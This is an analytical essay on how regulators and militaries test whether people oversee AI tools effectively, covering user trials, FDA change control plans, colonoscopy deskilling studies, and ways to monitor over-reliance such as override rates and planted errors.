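*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists and experiments with users. Checklists are simple but may not show whether oversight works. Experiments can show this, but they are expensive and their results depend on the setting.

An assessor with a checklist could confirm in an afternoon that a recruiter using software to rank job applicants can see the reasons for each ranking, change the order and switch the software off. Uber's test car would have passed a similar checklist, since its operator could steer and brake.

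In an experiment, 40 recruiters might each review 25 rankings, including five that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. If the recruiters corrected 60 of the 200 planted errors, the assessor would know that they missed 70%. But Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an overseer has to catch. Another part of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. These could include a catch rate, but they don't have to. The result also might not hold for a recruiter with 400 applications to read by Friday. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear when a provider should repeat such a test.

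Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that authorities can easily enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias. They also object that the Act puts this duty on providers, although over-reliance depends partly on workload and other conditions that the employer controls. They propose that harmonised standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and employers accountable.

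The most practical route seems to be a standard that requires an experiment with planted errors for systems that can do serious harm and accepts a checklist for the rest. The standard could also require the provider to publish the share of errors caught and the test conditions, even if it set no pass mark. An employer could then see that recruiters with plenty of time missed 70% of errors, and could hardly justify relying on its own busier recruiters to catch them.

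### Military testing with typical users

US law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions by typical military users. By then, engineers have usually checked that the equipment meets its specifications. In the operational test, an ordinary unit tries to carry out its mission with the equipment while other troops play an enemy who jams radios or sets up decoys. The contractor's employees can't take part, except in jobs they would also do in a real deployment.

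A test's result may depend on which users count as typical. For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people who work in or with the UK's armed forces and security services. Those in less senior positions, often in the army, tended to describe complete trust in automated systems. Pilots and others used to making their own decisions tended to trust a system only as far as they could control it. One interviewee, describing the chain of command, said "I trust something because I'm told to." Ten interviews are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that testing only with pilots could miss over-reliance among soldiers.

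The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether operational testing was adequate and whether the equipment is effective and suitable for combat. A major programme normally can't go beyond limited production until this testing is complete, though the law doesn't require a good result. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the director's office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, so it probably has less capacity to look closely at how operators behaved.

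Weapons that select and engage targets by themselves must also satisfy Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. Their design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where and for how long to switch on a system that then fires at incoming missiles without further approval.

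The directive is more specific about the conditions for that judgement. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. It must also show that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, stops or prompts for further instructions. Senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

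An operational test can show whether operators understand the display and can switch the weapon off in time. Testing whether their judgement was "appropriate" is much harder, because the directive gives no measure of it. The directive also doesn't require a test of whether operators would willingly delegate to the system, which DARPA tried to measure in its triage experiments.

### AI agents in command and control

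Many military AI systems don't fire weapons. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues cite its promise of rigorous testing and oversight, and ask whether current methods could support it. Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover a system that only presents options, even if a commander accepts nearly all of them.

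Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, which hold less well for agents. Some of these assumptions are about supervision. An agent that passes tasks to other agents is harder to understand, acts faster and gives its supervisor more to watch, so the presence of an operator is not evidence of oversight.

They did not assess how to test supervision, partly because the practices they reviewed didn't include methods for experiments with people. They also argue that nobody can judge whether operators rely on an agent appropriately until its performance is stable enough to measure. For example, a staff officer might learn in March that a planning agent estimates fuel well but often chooses bridges too weak for tanks. By June the agent has built up new memories, and it now chooses bridges well but estimates fuel badly. The officer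 still checks its bridges and trusts its fuel estimates, which was appropriate in March but is now dangerous.

For the system itself, Richard and colleagues propose replacing broad claims, such as "the agent is safe for planning", with narrow ones that evidence can support, each covering a defined kind of mission. Testers would examine the agent's whole sequence of actions, because an agent can skip a vital check and still reach a good plan. They would also measure how much results vary from run to run. Software would enforce some limits during use. Where evidence is missing or may go out of date, a named person would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and the approval would expire under specified conditions.

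These are research proposals, not military policy. They would make user tests more meaningful, because operators would at least be using a system whose behaviour someone had described. But expiry dates could be expensive. If each new tool or data source invalidated the evidence, a unit might have to repeat its user trial several times a year, and commanders would be tempted to grant extensions.

### Does a failed user test block approval?

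| | US medical devices | EU high-risk AI | US military systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | At least 15 people from each user group | The AI Act requires no user trial | Typical military users |
| What they measure | Use errors, close calls and understanding; accuracy with and without the software in reader studies | Whether the design lets people understand, override and stop the system | Whether a unit can carry out its mission in realistic conditions |
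| Who reviews the evidence | FDA | The provider or a notified body | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation; senior officials for autonomous weapons |
| Does failure block approval? | Often, if a better design could prevent serious errors | There is no set test to fail | Not automatically |

If 15 medics test a tool that suggests drug doses, and three of them accept a dose that would have killed the patient, the FDA would expect the company to find the cause and fix it. The agency would not accept a promise to improve the next version, or a promise of more training without evidence that the training works. It can accept the remaining errors only if the company shows that reducing them further is impractical and that the benefits outweigh the risk. The FDA's guidance isn't legally binding, and a company can propose another method, but the agency can refuse to allow the product on the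 market.

In the EU, the same result would be strong evidence that medics can't oversee the tool effectively, and a notified body could refuse to certify it. The medics' errors would probably be discovered, because EU medical-device law separately requires manufacturers to reduce use errors. No such law applies to hiring software. A provider that never tested its product with recruiters would have no failure to report and could sign its own declaration of conformity.

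Military testers would report the three errors, and senior officials could delay the tool, restrict it or send it to the field anyway. That freedom is defensible in wartime, when medics without the tool might make more fatal mistakes than medics with it. To find out whether they do, testers would need a second group of medics working without the tool.

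## Do the results still hold after approval?

Approval depends on tests of a particular version of a system, with particular users and cases. Afterwards, the manufacturer may update the model, users may develop new habits, and an organisation may use the system for other kinds of cases or give it to other staff. Any of these changes can make the evidence from user tests out of date, but regulators' detailed procedures mainly cover model updates.

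### When the model changes

Doctors may look less closely after an update that improves the model, as in the FDA's example of a better lesion detector. Suppose the AI marks 90 of every 100 growths in the bowel and the doctor finds half of the ten it misses, so together they find 95. After an update, the AI marks 95. If the doctor searched as carefully as before, they would find half of the remaining five, for an average total of 97.5. But if the doctor now relies on the marks and finds only one of the five, the total is 96. A test of the software alone would show that it found five more growths, although the doctor and the AI together found only one more.

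A new user test therefore makes sense when an update noticeably changes how often the system is wrong, what kinds of mistakes it makes, or what users see on the screen.

The FDA normally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can instead ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

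- a description of a limited number of specific changes, including how often the manufacturer expects to make them and whether they will happen automatically
- a protocol for developing and testing each change, with pass criteria set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

The manufacturer can then make those changes without returning to the FDA. These changes might include retraining the model on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner or improving results for a particular group of patients. If a retrained model fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. According to the FDA, significant changes outside the plan will probably need a new submission. The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider planned at the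 initial assessment don't count as substantial.

The FDA also recommends that labels tell users about the plan and that updates may change how the device performs. These labels are useful, but they don't show how users will respond to a change, which a manufacturer could find out by including a user test in the plan. For the bowel AI, the plan could require a new study with doctors whenever retraining cut the number of missed growths by more than a quarter.

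### When users change their habits

Users' habits can change while the software stays the same. Because the device hasn't changed, the manufacturer doesn't have to make a new submission to the FDA, so monitoring or a fixed schedule has to trigger any new test.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI for marking growths in late 2021. From then on, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from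 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

If AI caused this fall, it also affects how to interpret earlier trials. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, about three percentage points more than without it but still below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors in them did worse than usual when working without it. Raji and Liu raised a similar concern about judges who see recommendations in only some cases.

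There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they lacked data on some other factors, such as how long doctors spent looking. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients would also help explain why detection was low even with AI.

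Osmani also questions whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The result is the same for a patient examined without AI, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

The European Commission and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science funded the study. Four of the researchers had received fees from Olympus, which made the AI, but those fees would be unlikely to bias them towards finding that AI does harm.

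Later studies have not found a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Given the margin of error, the true fall could be up to about five percentage points, so a lasting fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

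The Norwegian study doesn't directly contradict the Polish one, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. A Japanese study of 4,712 patients, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is closer to the Polish situation, because one hospital had AI in only half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline over three years, but the doctors also gained experience in that time, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

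Hospitals therefore have reason to check whether AI has made their doctors worse, especially if the AI is available only some of the time, but they shouldn't assume that it has.

### When the cases or users are new

A system may also be used on cases unlike those in its tests. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did poorly in an independent test after hospitals had started using it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, it gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nurses who had learned to act on a better model's warnings could easily over-rely on this one.

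Results also vary between users. In the Norwegian study, the seven less experienced doctors found growths in 39.5% of examinations with AI, up from 31.9% before, but the experienced doctors found no more than before. Testing only one group would have given a poor estimate of the AI's value for the other.

A new type of user, patient or equipment is therefore a good reason for a new test. A new city or a first winter with snow is also a good reason to retest a driverless car. The FDA generally requires a new submission when a manufacturer changes a device's intended use, and a change control plan can't cover such a change. But if a hospital gives an approved tool to less experienced staff, the manufacturer hasn't changed anything and may not know about it.

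### What studies of systems in use can show

Once a system is in use, researchers can study far more people than a user test could include, but they have a harder time working out what caused any change they find.

A 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues compared emergency care across 174,648 visits to US hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced an AI that helps staff judge how urgently patients need treatment. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection of critical illness rose from 78.8% to 83.1% and care became faster.

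With so many visits, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but other changes over the same period could explain it, such as new staff, a different season or a campaign to shorten waiting times. The researchers also had commercial ties. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation of the same kind of tool, lists three of them as staff of Danaher Diagnostics.

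A comparison group helps to separate a system's effect from everything else that changed. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) compares 42 randomly chosen US Veterans hospitals and clinics that received a colonoscopy AI with 97 that did not. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a relative gain of 4.9 percentage points. Random selection should largely even out other differences between the two groups.

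Cotte and colleagues' own study had no comparison group. It followed 1,470 adults who used Ada Health's symptom checker through the app of CUF, a private hospital network in Portugal. Participants said what care they planned to seek before and after using the checker, and the researchers used medical records and an email survey to find out what care they sought. Three senior doctors then judged what level of care each visit required, without knowing the person's plans or the checker's advice. Among 382 people who did not go to an emergency department, 29.8% had planned appropriate care before using the checker, and 64.4% sought appropriate care afterwards.

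Most of that improvement came after people had read the advice and stated their new plans. At that point, only 35.3% of the same 363 people planned appropriate care, up from 30.0%. They then saw links for booking appointments or video consultations, which may have influenced them more than the advice did. Some people's symptoms will also have changed. Without a similar group who didn't use the checker, the study can't show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

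The results are also incomplete because the researchers never found out what 749 of the participants did. Among those whose plans and behaviour they knew, only 13.4% had planned to seek emergency care but 21.2% did, yet the researchers describe emergency visits as reduced in the paper's discussion. The German research ministry funded the study through an EU programme, and ten of the 11 authors worked for Ada Health or CUF. A randomised trial could offer the checker to only some of the app's users and compare the care that the two groups sought.

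### How can reliance be monitored in service?

The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that users reject. Most systems can log it automatically, but it is hard to interpret. In this invented example, the rate halves for two very different reasons:

| Per 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations | At launch | Later, with a better system | Later, with less attentive users |
|---|---|---|---|
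| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 80 | 32 | 40 |
| Right recommendations overruled | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Override rate | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong final decisions | 40 | 26 | 70 |

A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell whether wrong decisions had fallen by a third or nearly doubled.

In this example, it would be misleading to have experts audit only the cases where the person and the system disagreed. The experts would find that the less attentive users were right in 40 of their 50 overrides (80%), while users of the better system were right in only 32 of 50 (64%). The audit would miss the less attentive users' main failing, which is accepting wrong recommendations, because those cases look like agreement in the records.

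The experts therefore need to check a random sample of accepted recommendations too. In a sample of 200, they would expect about 13 errors among the less attentive users and about two among users of the better system. If users sometimes record their own decision before seeing the advice, the experts can also see when someone changed a right answer to a wrong one, as in laboratory studies of reliance.

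Planted test cases measure attention more directly. The organisation adds some recommendations that it knows are wrong and counts how many the users reject. With 50 planted errors, users of the better system in the table would reject about 40 and the less attentive users about 20, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags. In medicine, the safest test would mix old cases into a radiologist's normal work, so that no patient is treated on the basis of wrong advice.

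Planted errors, like failures staged in a simulator before approval, may make people more alert if they know errors are being planted. That is welcome in everyday work, but it means the results may not apply once the planting stops. A hospital could also decide in advance what to do with the results, such as repeating the full user test if staff catch fewer than 60% of the planted errors.

None of these methods shows how well people would work if the system failed. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend auditing performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. They argue that when AI takes over a task, doctors may reasonably shift their attention to other parts of the job, provided they keep enough skill to manage when the AI fails or misleads them.

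If the AI works, switching it off could leave some patients with undetected adenomas, about 49 per 1,000 colonoscopies going by the Veterans study. Practice on simulated cases avoids this, although people may behave differently when no patient is at risk.

Checks on unaided performance also need a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, a hospital would need more than 800 examinations without AI in each period. The 19 Polish doctors averaged only 76 each across both periods, so a hospital could detect a decline across a whole department much sooner than in any one doctor.
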